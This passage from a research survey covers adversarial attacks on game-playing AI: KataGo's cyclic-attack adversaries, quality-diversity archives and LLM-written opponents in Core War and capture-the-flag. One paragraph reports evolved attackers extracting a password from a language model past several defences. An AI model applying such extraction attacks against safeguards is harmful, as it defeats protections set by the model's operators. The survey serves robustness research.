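To test it, Tseng and colleagues first trained a ninth adversary from the eighth, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. They then trained another adversary from the same early, ring-free version that had led to the gift attack, without using any victims from the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the victim's compute.

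Although this adversary had a different starting point, it also learned a cyclic attack. It is called the atari adversary, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that position. At the critical moment, it threatens to cut the victim's ring. The victim connects the ring instead of capturing one of the exposed stones, and that move fills the last empty point that was keeping the ring alive.

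The atari adversary was allowed 600 visits to the victim's 512, but it won 13% of games even without any search. That is far more than a player who loses to amateurs should win against a superhuman program, so the extra search doesn't explain its success.

The 5% figure makes the defence look worse than it was, because the victim's compute includes the 21,681 GPU-days that KataGo had spent learning ordinary Go. The original adversary and the nine rounds of defence, including the attacks used in them, added about 6,600 GPU-days. The atari adversary took 1,401, about a fifth of that added compute. It was also much less successful against a victim with more search, winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

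The table gives the adversaries' win rates, in per cent, at the settings Tseng and colleagues report. The last column compares the total compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier versions, with the compute used to train its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute, % of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97 | – | 10 |
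| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 47 | – | 13 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91 | – | – | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 65 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | – | 75 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | – | 59 | 42 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81 | 4 | – | 5 |
| After nine rounds | Stalling cyclic | 91 | 5 | – | 9 |

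The defences made attacks harder. Against defended networks at 4,096 visits, no adversary in the table matched the original adversary's 97% win rate. But at that visit count the nine-round victim, which looks nearly secure against two of its attackers, loses most of its games to the third.

Tseng and colleagues also judge robustness by whether a person could have avoided the program's mistakes. All the defences failed by this standard. An amateur who took over from the program in time could escape most of the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

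### Changing the network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points. In a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that such a network learns to judge a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. Wu estimated that a simple method like this would work more than 99.9% of the time, which leaves little pressure to learn a better one for groups that form rings.

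To test whether convolution caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program trained entirely through self-play and, with enough search, reached the level of top professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, a level of search at which they estimate the program is superhuman. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, though a deeper transformer might do better.

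The transformer's errors could depend on a single stone. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, but the program at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone broke the ring and lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which was about right.

Combining the two designs may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' recorded games, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. However, these were old games against a different program, and an adversary trained against the mixed network might find other positions that it misjudges. Similarly, the original adversary scored only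 2.5% against the vision transformer but did better after fine-tuning.

KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against adversaries. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with so many other features of a position that some combinations will always be missing from training.

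### Poor generalisation or too little variety?

One interpretation of these results is that neural networks generalise too narrowly from the attacks they train on. The adversaries from the nine rounds differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences are minor to a person, and anyone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. The victim had to learn each version separately, and a new adversary could always find one it had not learned. In terms of the covering argument, the victim's results change so abruptly between similar opponents that even a large pool leaves gaps.

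The other interpretation is that the victim never trained against a diverse pool. Each adversary in the series was trained starting from the previous one, so all of them descended from the original cyclic attack, and their training did not reward them for being different. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly even against the victims they were meant to beat, so the victim faced weak opponents in the defence rounds that followed. The series did not include the gift attack. Gleave and colleagues' hardened runner had likewise trained against only one adversary before new ones beat it.

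Tseng and colleagues name the generalisation of defences and diversity in training as the two main gaps. They think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program. The obstacle is the compute needed to train the adversaries, which took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with 282 for the victims.

Some of their results favour each interpretation. The atari adversary used rings, which the victim had met in every round, so a missing category of attack can't explain its success. But the victim did learn something general about rings. An outside cyclic adversary, trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against the nine-round victim. Resistance to this adversary improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off, as one might expect if later rounds added little that was new. The defence therefore worked against an unfamiliar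 version of the attack, but not against adversaries trained specifically to beat it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training two copies of the same network against different pools, with equal numbers of adversaries, similar strength and the same total compute. One pool would be a series like Tseng and colleagues', with each adversary developed from the last. The other would contain adversaries developed from separate starting points and chosen because they attack in different ways, including gifts and many kinds of ring. The researchers would then freeze both networks and measure how much compute new adversaries needed to win half their games against each at several levels of search.

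If the victim trained on the varied pool took much more compute to beat, lack of diversity would be a large part of the problem. If both victims took equally little compute to beat, poor generalisation would be the better explanation, at least for pools of that size. Repeating the comparison with larger pools would show whether extra variety kept increasing the compute needed for an attack.

Each victim would need several new adversaries, because adversary training is unpredictable. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly improving, while the atari adversary improved steadily and then stalled. A smaller board would reduce the compute needed, but Tseng and colleagues recommend at least 13 by 13, since most of their attacks fail on very small boards.

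## Archives of opponents sorted by behaviour, 2015 to 2026

To test whether varied adversaries make a Go program more robust, researchers would first need a collection of strong adversaries that attack in different ways. Quality diversity algorithms search directly for such collections. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It sorts candidates by behaviour, and each competes only with others that behave similarly.

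### A grid with one place per cell

MAP-Elites works as follows:

1. Choose a few measures of behaviour and divide each into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
2. Create some random candidates, measure their behaviour and fitness, and put each in its cell.
3. Pick a stored candidate at random and mutate a copy of it.
4. Put the mutant in its cell if the cell is empty. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever candidate is fitter.
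5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

Suppose the candidates are opponents in a war game, and their fitness is their win rate against the learner. The grid sorts them by when they attack (early, midway or late) and how much of their army they hold back (a little or a lot), which gives six cells. The archive starts with three random opponents. Opponent A attacks early, holds back a little and wins 60% of its games. Opponent B attacks midway, holds back a little and wins 50%. Opponent C attacks late, holds back a lot and wins 10%. The table compares MAP-Elites with a search that keeps the three strongest opponents regardless of behaviour.

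| New opponent | Behaviour | Win rate | MAP-Elites | Search for strength alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, mutated from B | Early, little | 55% | Discards D, because A is stronger | Keeps D and drops C |
| E, mutated from C | Late, much | 15% | Replaces C with E | Has lost C |
| F, mutated from E | Late, little | 70% | Puts F in an empty cell | Has lost C |

F is the strongest opponent, but it descends from C, the weakest. A search that selects only for strength discards C at the first step, so it can reach F only through other ancestors. MAP-Elites keeps C because no other opponent behaves like it. Keeping weak candidates uses extra games, and many never produce strong descendants, but even a weak opponent may give the learner practice against an unusual style.

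The grid ensures variety only in the behaviours it measures. If F attacks late from the north and another opponent attacks late from the south, they share a cell and the archive keeps only one, even if the learner needs a different defence against each. Two opponents in one cell can still be far apart in the sense of the covering argument. Adding measures would help, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measures, like the size of the pool in that argument. ROMANCE's archive compares attackers' choices directly instead of using a grid.

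### MADRID: a map of one agent's mistakes

MADRID, which searches for football situations that an agent handles badly, is based on MAP-Elites. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applied MADRID to TiZero, then the leading AI for the eleven-a-side version of Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster.

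Each situation is a set of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players, and a mutation shifts these positions at random. MADRID keeps a separate 160-cell grid of ball positions for each of 51 reference policies, or 8,160 cells in total. The reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three bots built into the game.

Fitness is TiZero's regret, meaning how much better the best possible policy would have done from the same position. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so MADRID substitutes a reference policy:

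regret ≈ V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second does, and 0 if there is no goal. Each situation lasts for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match, and MADRID averages the regret over four attempts. The highest possible regret is 2. One situation reached 1.75, which can happen if the reference policy scores in all four attempts while TiZero, in its place, concedes in three and the fourth ends without a goal.

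Searching for high regret screens out hopeless situations, because regret is zero when no policy could do better than TiZero, however badly TiZero does. A search that only minimised TiZero's score would fill the archive with positions that no policy could defend, much like the physically impossible conditions in Dong and colleagues' helicopter example.

TiZero did better than the reference policies from random positions. But in about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a reference policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored against TiZero within the short time allowed. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried filling the grid with new random positions instead of mutating stored ones. Random filling worked about as well at first but then fell behind, which suggests that the stored positions did act as stepping stones.

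TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and it sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could walk slowly past three defenders and score. It also shot from narrow angles and failed to pass to better-placed teammates, although even the built-in bots made such passes.

The archive probably overstates some of these weaknesses, because it keeps the highest of many averages, each taken over four attempts in a game with a lot of chance. Its situations also differ mainly in where the ball is, so the same mistake can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues identified the distinct weaknesses by watching the highest-scoring situations. They left retraining TiZero on these situations to future work, so MADRID is evidence that a strong agent has many flaws, but not that training on an archive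 of them makes an agent more robust.

### Evolving both sides in turn

MADRID's target never changes, so its archive only covers ways to beat that one agent. Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites, or GAME, evolves both sides. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, call the sides Red and Blue and proceed as follows:

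1. Pick 100 random Blue policies as fixed opponents, and give each an archive with room for 25 Red policies.
2. Evolve Red policies for 100,000 games. Each new policy is a variation on stored ones from any archive, plays one opponent chosen at random, and can enter only that opponent's archive.
3. Sort all the stored Red policies into 100 groups by behaviour, and take the strongest from each group.
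4. Use these 100 as the fixed opponents for a new generation of Blue policies, then switch sides again, for 20 generations in all.

GAME measures behaviour from video by passing five evenly spaced frames of a game through CLIP, an existing image model that turns each frame into 512 numbers. The resulting 2,560 numbers describe the game, so nobody has to choose behaviour measures by hand.

A grid over 2,560 numbers is infeasible, so each archive spreads its 25 places across the behaviours that occur. If a new policy's game differs more from every stored game than the two most similar stored games differ from each other, the new policy replaces one of the two policies that played them. Otherwise, it enters the archive only if it is fitter than the policy whose game is most similar to its own.

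This measure has flaws too. It misses differences that aren't visible in images and counts visible differences that don't matter. The video shows both sides, so a policy can look new just because its opponent did something new.

Anne and colleagues tested GAME on Parabellum, a battle game with 160 units on each side, including archers, cavalry and healers. A behaviour tree, a small program of conditions and actions, controls all the units on one side. The researchers ran six versions of the algorithm three times each and then played policies from different generations against each other.

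A version of the algorithm that kept only the strongest policy against each opponent produced a much narrower range of visible behaviour. In one run, after eight generations it stopped producing new challenges, which are policies that rank their opponents in an order no earlier policy did. In the full algorithm, about 80% of the selected policies were new challenges in the second and third generations and about 60% by the end.

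Replacing the video with two hand-made measures, the surviving units' health and the length of the battle, also narrowed the range. But the researchers measured this range with the same image model that the other versions used to select policies, which favoured those versions. The version with hand-made measures did well in a tournament between the best policies.

The strongest policies came from a version that measured fitness only by the damage done to the other side. Versions that also rewarded small programs did worse, perhaps because they removed code that had no effect yet but could have become useful. In one of the three damage-only runs, more Red policies began to target weak archers, and Blue policies responded by healing their archers.

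These results show that GAME produces varied and fairly strong policies. Anne and colleagues did not train a separate learner against these policies, so the experiment can't show whether the policies would make good training opponents.

Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2026), in an online account with the same title, came closer to testing robustness with a comparison on the card game Hearthstone. They compared GAME, which evolved decks against many opponents, with ordinary MAP-Elites, which evolved them against a single starting deck. When the two sets of decks played each other, GAME's were significantly better in seven of ten comparisons and slightly better in the other three. GAME's decks also did about as well as MAP-Elites' decks against the starting decks, although GAME's had not evolved against those decks.

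However, GAME's decks were less diverse than those from ordinary MAP-Elites. Ordinary MAP-Elites can use every place in its archive for a different behaviour, while GAME divides its places among many opponents and often stores similar decks for several of them, so a large archive may contain much less variety than its size suggests.

### Choosing opponents by tournament

In the original version of GAME, a stored policy may have a high score only because it faced a weak opponent. The follow-up, *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, plays every stored policy against every current fixed opponent before choosing the next generation's opponents. With 50 opponents and 20 places in each archive, this takes 50,000 games per generation.

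The Ranking method then orders each policy's opponents by how well the policy does against them, and compares policies by that order. Suppose the policies are cats chasing mice, and cat A catches mouse 1 fastest, then mouse 2, then mouse 3. Cat B is slower against each mouse but has the same order, while cat C has the reverse order. A and B pose the same kind of challenge, so Ranking puts them in one group and keeps only A, the stronger. C goes in another group, since a mouse that does well against A may do badly against C. A second method, Pareto, treats the score against each opponent as a separate objective and favours policies that no other policy matches or beats on all of them.

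The study compared both methods with the original selection by video and with random selection. It ran each version 20 times on three games, with the same total number of matches for each version. In the cat-and-mouse game, the cat is faster but turns slowly, and a score above 0.5 means it caught the mouse. The table gives median results for cats.

| Selection method | Highest win rate of any cat | Worst score of the most robust cat | Worst score when the best cat faces each mouse |
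|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 56.7% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Pareto | 52.6% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Original (video) | 42.0% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Random | 39.5% | 0.35 | 0.48 |

For each mouse in the test, at least one of the 50 cats from a typical Ranking run could catch it, but no single cat could catch them all. The results in the last column depend on always picking the right cat, just as Chong and colleagues' combined scores depend on a perfect gating mechanism. Ranking improved the set of cats far more than it improved the most robust individual. For mice, the most robust individual's worst score was 0.17 with Ranking and 0.18 with random selection.

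Selecting opponents by how their games looked worked no better overall than selecting them at random, which casts some doubt on the video measure. How the archived games looked depended on who was playing, so a policy that looked unusual against one opponent may have looked ordinary against the rest.

The test opponents were the final sets from all 20 runs of all four versions, 4,000 on each side. Nearly all were new to any given policy, but every one came from some version of GAME. As in the earlier study, the researchers did not train a learner on the finished sets or train new adversaries against the best policies.

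Digital Red Queen, in which language models write the opponents, also uses MAP-Elites to keep its candidates varied.

### Breeding scenarios for a learner

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, Song and Schneider (2022) used evolutionary search while training an agent and measured what the agent gained from it. Their method evolves scenarios, such as obstacle courses or motor failures, for a single robot with no opponent. Each scenario is a variable-length list of the numbers that the simulator would normally draw at random.

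Before each round of training, the method generates 100 random scenarios and tests the current learner on them. The scenarios it fails become parents of new ones. Crossover replaces a random section of one parent with a section of another, and mutation inserts a random section into a tenth of the scenarios. Once 100 to 300 failed scenarios have accumulated, the learner trains on them with an ordinary gradient-based reinforcement-learning algorithm.

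The tests used 1,000 to 2,500 random scenarios for each task. This table gives the percentage that ended in failure, such as a fall or a crash. In PRMDP, an adversary interferes with the learner's actions. POET evolves obstacle courses by mutation alone and trains a separate agent for each.

| Training | Obstacle course | Fixed course, motor faults | Lunar lander | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
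| No adversary | 10.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| RARL | 91.3 | 6.0 | 73.6 | 79.0 | 85.6 |
| PRMDP | 11.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| POET | 85.0 | 100 | 29.5 | 12.3 | 25.0 |
| Genetic curriculum | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

The genetic curriculum had the lowest failure rate on every task. Its advantage over training without an adversary was clear on the obstacle course and the lunar lander, but on the walker and the hopper it was small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the improvement does not show up in average reward, which rose by only 4% on the obstacle course while failures fell by more than 60%.

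POET did about as well on its own courses as its developers had reported, but failed on most courses from the full range. An evolved set of challenges can therefore cover only a small part of what a learner will meet. Song and Schneider attribute POET's failures partly to its reliance on mutation, which moves slowly away from the starting course, and partly to the way it divides training among many agents.

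They also tested their method on the obstacle course with parts of it removed. The last column of the next table is the average number of values that had to change between one training scenario and the next.

| Training scenarios | Failure rate (%) | Difference between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random scenarios | 10.2 | 22.7 |
| Random scenarios that the learner fails | 24.5 | 23.3 |
| Genetic curriculum without crossover | 17.6 | 20.9 |
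| Genetic curriculum without mutation | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Full genetic curriculum | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| A single failed scenario | 33.3 | 0 |

Diversity helped the learner only when successive scenarios were also related. Training on a varied set of hard scenarios was worse than training on ordinary ones. The full method's scenarios differed from one another only about half as much, because crossover gives them sections in common, and Song and Schneider suggest that this helps skills learned in one carry over to the next. Some variety was still needed. Without mutation, scenarios covered a narrower range and failures doubled, and repeating a single scenario gave the worst result.

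The test scenarios came from the simulator's usual random generator, and the method built its curriculum from the same kinds of numbers. The results are good evidence of fewer failures across the normal range of scenarios, but nobody searched for new scenarios that would defeat the learner after training.

Song (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, extended the method to games with opponents and called this version GEMS. Each scenario specifies which opponent to face, a script of actions for an additional agent, and the environment's settings. Crossover and mutation alter these scenarios, and selection uses regret and game results. The thesis reports better results than leading methods in competitive and cooperative games. The tests included round-robin games against agents trained by those methods and, in a sumo game, an outside agent from OpenAI.

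### Pairing opponents with environments

An opponent that charges straight ahead may be dangerous in an open field and harmless in a maze. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, therefore choose each training opponent together with a level, meaning a particular layout of the environment. They illustrate the reason with a table of a learner's regret against three opponents on four levels:

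| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Opponent C and level 3 have the highest average regrets, but the regret for that pair is only 0.4. The learner is weakest against opponent A on level 1, where its regret is 0.6. A method that chose opponents and levels separately would miss that pair.

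MAESTRO saves frozen copies of the learner as opponents and keeps a list of high-regret levels for each. It usually picks the opponent whose list contains the highest-regret level; with ten opponents, it picks that one 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. Half the time, the learner trains on a level from the chosen opponent's list. Otherwise, it plays a new random level without updating its policy, and the level is added to the list if its regret is high enough.

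MAESTRO uses selection but no other evolutionary step. It has no crossover or mutation because a random generator produces the levels and the opponents are past versions of the learner. Since the best possible score is unknown, MAESTRO estimates regret from the learner's performance, for example by comparing the learner's best result so far on a level with the result the learner currently expects.

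Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six combinations of older methods for choosing levels and opponents. They ran each method ten times on a laser-tag game and five times on a two-car racing game. The trained agents then played agents from the other methods on levels designed by people, including Formula 1 tracks, and MAESTRO's agents had the best overall results in both games. They also beat specialists trained for the same number of updates on only the test level, which MAESTRO's agents had never seen.

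This is direct evidence of better play against unseen opponents, though all the agents had trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The levels were new too, so part of MAESTRO's lead may come from better driving or navigation. But in laser tag, choosing opponents at random or by win rate gave worse results with the rest of the method unchanged, so the choice of opponents did contribute.

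The study gives no comparable evidence that the opponents themselves were diverse. They were all earlier versions of one learner, so the pool would lack any strategy the learner never tried. Samvelyan and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in a game where both players see everything, the learner's policy can't be exploited on any level in the curriculum. Laser tag doesn't meet that condition, because each agent sees only a five-by-five area in front of it. The researchers did not train new adversaries against the finished agents, so it is unknown how exploitable those agents were in practice.

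## Opponents written as programs by language models, 2025 to 2026

MAESTRO's opponents were all earlier versions of its learner, so its pool could not contain a strategy the learner had never tried. A language model can supply other strategies, learned from text and code written by people. In most work since 2025, the model writes each opponent as a short program that maps observations to actions.

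### A language model as the mutation step

A small random change to a list of numbers, such as network weights, usually leaves a policy that still works, but a random change to a program's text usually breaks it. A language model therefore makes the changes instead. It receives a working program, the rules of the game and often some recent results, and returns a modified version. As in ordinary evolution, the new program then plays some games, and the results determine whether it survives to become a parent.

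Suppose a program steers a pursuer towards its target's current position. Changing a random character would probably stop the program from running. A language model might rewrite it to estimate the target's speed and steer towards where the target will be a second later. Random mutation would need many lucky changes in a row to make the same improvement, and most of those changes would be useless on their own.

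The same substitution works in PSRO, where *Code-Space Response Oracles* has a language model write the best responses instead of training them.

In most of these studies the learner is also a program, improved by the same loop, and no reinforcement learning takes place. The studies can show whether programs evolved against a varied pool cope with unseen opponents, but they don't test whether a neural network trained on the same pool would cope equally well. It is reasonable to infer that a network would also benefit from the variety, since any learner needs to meet a range of strategies. But a rule such as "head for where the target will be" works against many opponents, while a network's play can change abruptly between similar opponents, as KataGo's did.

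### Foundation Model Self-Play

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, evolved both sides of a chase called Car Tag. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader is slower and turns freely. The evader scores the share of 1,000 time steps for which it stays free, and the pursuer scores the rest. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side under each of four versions of the method:

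| Version | What the model is asked for | What the method keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A better program, given the latest result | The current program for each side |
| Novelty search | A program unlike those it is shown | Every program judged new, however badly it plays |
| Quality diversity | A program unlike those it is shown | New kinds of program, and the better of two similar ones |
| Control | A new program, with no results to learn from | The current program for each side |

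The quality-diversity version resembles MAP-Elites, but nobody has to choose the measures of behaviour. An embedding model turns each program's text into 64 numbers, so that similar programs get similar numbers. The language model then compares a new program with its nearest neighbours in the archive and judges whether it is really different. A program judged different joins the archive, while any other replaces its nearest neighbour only if it plays better.

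This compares the programs' code rather than how they play. Two programs can use different algorithms and still make much the same moves, so the archive may hold less variety than it appears to. A ROMANCE archive has the same problem if it is full of attackers that target identical Marines.

The programs used a wide range of methods. Some pursuers simulated many possible continuations before each move, others predicted the evader's path from its past positions, and some evaders steered around imaginary objects. Dharna and colleagues entered the best pursuer and evader from each version in a tournament with human-written programs. Only the quality-diversity version produced both a strong pursuer and a strong evader, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

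Even the control, which received no results, produced a strong pursuer. Dharna and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had already learned good pursuit algorithms from textbooks and public code. If so, the tournament measured the model's prior knowledge more than the search. The search had a larger effect on the variety of programs. On a map that sorted all the programs into 625 cells by their text, the quality-diversity version had the best average score, which rises when more cells are filled and when the programs in them are stronger. It would be the natural choice for building a training pool, though nobody trained a separate learner on its archive.

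In a second game, attackers tried to obtain a password from a language model behind one of seven defences. The control never got past the harder defences, so prior knowledge was not enough. The three evolving versions found successful specialist attackers for each of the first six defences, but none beat the seventh, which combined several earlier ones. When the method evolved defenders instead, they soon blocked 18 successful attackers from the earlier runs. As with KataGo, blocking known attackers doesn't show how the finished defence would fare against new ones.

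### One Core War opponent, or a growing history

Core War, a programming game from 1984, has a large supply of human-written opponents. Two or more programs share a simulated computer's memory, a ring of 8,000 cells. Each program tries to crash the others and can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its opponents' code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved such programs, using GPT-4.1 mini to mutate them and MAP-Elites to keep the candidates varied.

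Fitness rewards both surviving and eliminating others. In a battle between N programs, N points are spread evenly over the time steps, and the programs still running at each step share that step's points. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

The first experiment evolved a separate opponent for each of 294 human-written programs, over 1,000 iterations. Together, the evolved programs beat 89.1% of the human-written programs and beat or tied 96.3%. On average, a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human-written programs.

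The first two figures are close to training scores, because the set includes a specialist evolved against each of the 294 opponents. They also depend on always picking the right specialist, as the perfect gating mechanism does in Chong and colleagues' work on the prisoner's dilemma. The 27.9% is close to a test on unseen opponents, since each program had trained against only one of the 294. Training against a single opponent evidently produced programs that generalized poorly, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

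In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran evolution in rounds, starting from each of 96 human programs. Each round evolved a new program to beat the champions of earlier rounds, all placed in the memory together, and then added the new champion to the list, forming a hall of fame with one entry per round. A setting K limits how many past champions the new program faces, so with K = 1 it faces only the latest.

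The champions then played one-on-one against 317 human-written programs. The share they beat or tied, averaged over the 96 runs, rose from round to round. One of the stronger champions beat 80.1% and beat or tied 84.5%. Facing as many as ten past champions instead of one cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77%.

The longer history clearly reduced cycling. It is much less clear whether the programs needed it to play well against unseen opponents, since the share rose at every value of K, including K = 1.

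One possible reason is that every round started its search from all the earlier champions, so a skill could survive in the code after the opponent that made it useful had left the training set. Starting this way also meant that later champions built on more search. Running the same total amount of search against one fixed opponent would show how much of the improvement came from changing opponents and how much from searching for longer.

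### Were the 317 programs unseen?

Kumar and colleagues call the 317 test programs unseen. They took these programs from two public collections but don't say whether they removed the 96 starting programs first, so the test set may include some of the starting programs.

Each run includes only one human program, the one it starts from, and every later opponent is evolved. At most one of a run's 317 test opponents is therefore familiar, which could change its score by about 0.3 percentage points. Shared code could matter slightly more, because the starting program can also be a parent, and its descendants can inherit parts of a human design that other programs in the same collections may share. This makes the second experiment's scores hard to compare with the 27.9% from the first, which did not start from human code.

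With those reservations, the 317 are a large set of outside opponents, but none is a newly trained adversary. Nobody froze a champion and evolved a program specifically to beat it, although the method would make this easy.

Over the rounds, champions from different runs became more alike in their results against the 317 programs, while their code stayed just as varied. The trend was weak and showed up only across many runs. But it suggests that a training pool of final champions from separate runs would offer less variety of opposition than its size implies, and that a measure based on the programs' text, like the one in Foundation Model Self-Play, would not detect this. Champions from several rounds might make a better pool.

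Keeping candidates varied helped within a run. When Kumar and colleagues put every candidate in a single MAP-Elites cell, so that only the fittest one survived, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

### Capture-the-flag: adding champions and reweighting opponents

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Static Evaluation*) were preparing for a contest in which two teams of three boats try to capture each other's flag. They turned to evolved code after their reinforcement-learning policies could not beat handwritten strategies. Their system, FAMOU, starts from four handwritten strategies and uses a language model to rewrite whole files of 500 to 1,700 lines.

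FAMOU adds each new champion to the opponent pool, so later candidates have to beat it as well as the original opponents. It also finds the opponent that the champion beats least often and doubles that opponent's weight in the fitness score.

Suppose there are five opponents with a weight of 0.2 each. If the hardest opponent's weight rises to 0.4, the other four share 0.6 instead of 0.8, so each falls to 0.15. For a strategy that wins 90% of its games against those four and 10% against the hardest, fitness falls from 0.74 to 0.58. Winning another tenth of the games against the hardest opponent now adds 0.04 to fitness instead of 0.02.

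This moves selection from the plain average towards the worst case, much like AlphaStar's prioritised opponents. The same opponent's weight can be doubled only twice. A second doubling would raise it to 0.8 and leave the others 0.05 each, and a third would make the others' weights negative.

The third change is that FAMOU replays the leading candidates for 20 games against each opponent before it promotes one to champion. Evolution scored candidates on only three games per opponent, which made the scores noisy. In early tests, the ranking from those scores had a correlation of 0.11 with the ranking from 20 to 40 games, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so choosing champions by the three-game scores was not far from choosing at random.

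Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, two other systems that evolve code with language models but keep a fixed set of opponents. They ran each system three times with each of two language models, for 400 iterations. The final strategies played five opponents used in training and five held back. These are the average win rates in per cent:

| System | Language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents |
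|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 34.2 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8 | 31.2 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3 | 33.5 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2 | 26.2 |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the training opponents, but its win rate fell by more than half against unseen ones. FAMOU led by 27.5 points against the unseen opponents, several times the variation between runs, so a test on the training opponents alone would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order. With Gemini, FAMOU's lead was smaller and its runs varied more.

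The unseen opponents were handwritten strategies, as were four of the five training opponents. Some of the unseen opponents also share techniques with the training opponents, such as dividing roles among the boats by auction. They come from outside the group of evolved champions in FAMOU's pool, but they are fairly similar to the original training set. Five opponents is also a small sample of the strategies another team might bring.

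### What FAMOU's comparison can't separate

All the systems ran for the same number of iterations, but FAMOU played more games per iteration because its evaluations were longer and its pool grew. Some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

Li and colleagues also removed FAMOU's three changes one at a time, using Gemini. They scored each version against all ten opponents, weighting win rate at 70% and winning margin at 30%. The full system scored 0.521. Without new champions in the pool it scored 0.450, without reweighting 0.424, and without the longer evaluation 0.385. Removing all three changes gave 0.432, a higher score than removing only the longer evaluation gave.

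Each reduced version ran only once, and three runs of the full system with the same model had a standard deviation of 0.108, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The score also combines results against seen and unseen opponents, so the experiment can't show which change helped against the unseen ones. Accurate scoring quite possibly helped as much as the growing pool.

The contest was a better test because other teams had built the opponents. FAMOU's strategy came first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation. These results don't isolate the effect of the pool either, but they make it unlikely that the strategy had adapted only to its developers' own opponents.

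Direct matches between the evolved strategies showed the usual intransitivity. With DeepSeek as the language model, OpenEvolve's strategies beat ShinkaEvolve's despite scoring lower on the benchmark.

A related system replaces its opponents instead of collecting them. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) evolves the search code that a game program uses to look ahead. Candidates first play standard programs. Once they stop improving, the best candidate is frozen and becomes the opponent for the next stage. The evolved code did well against 15 established search methods on games it had not trained on. This tests transfer to new games but gives little evidence of how the code would fare against opponents designed to beat it.

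### Training a network on partners written as code

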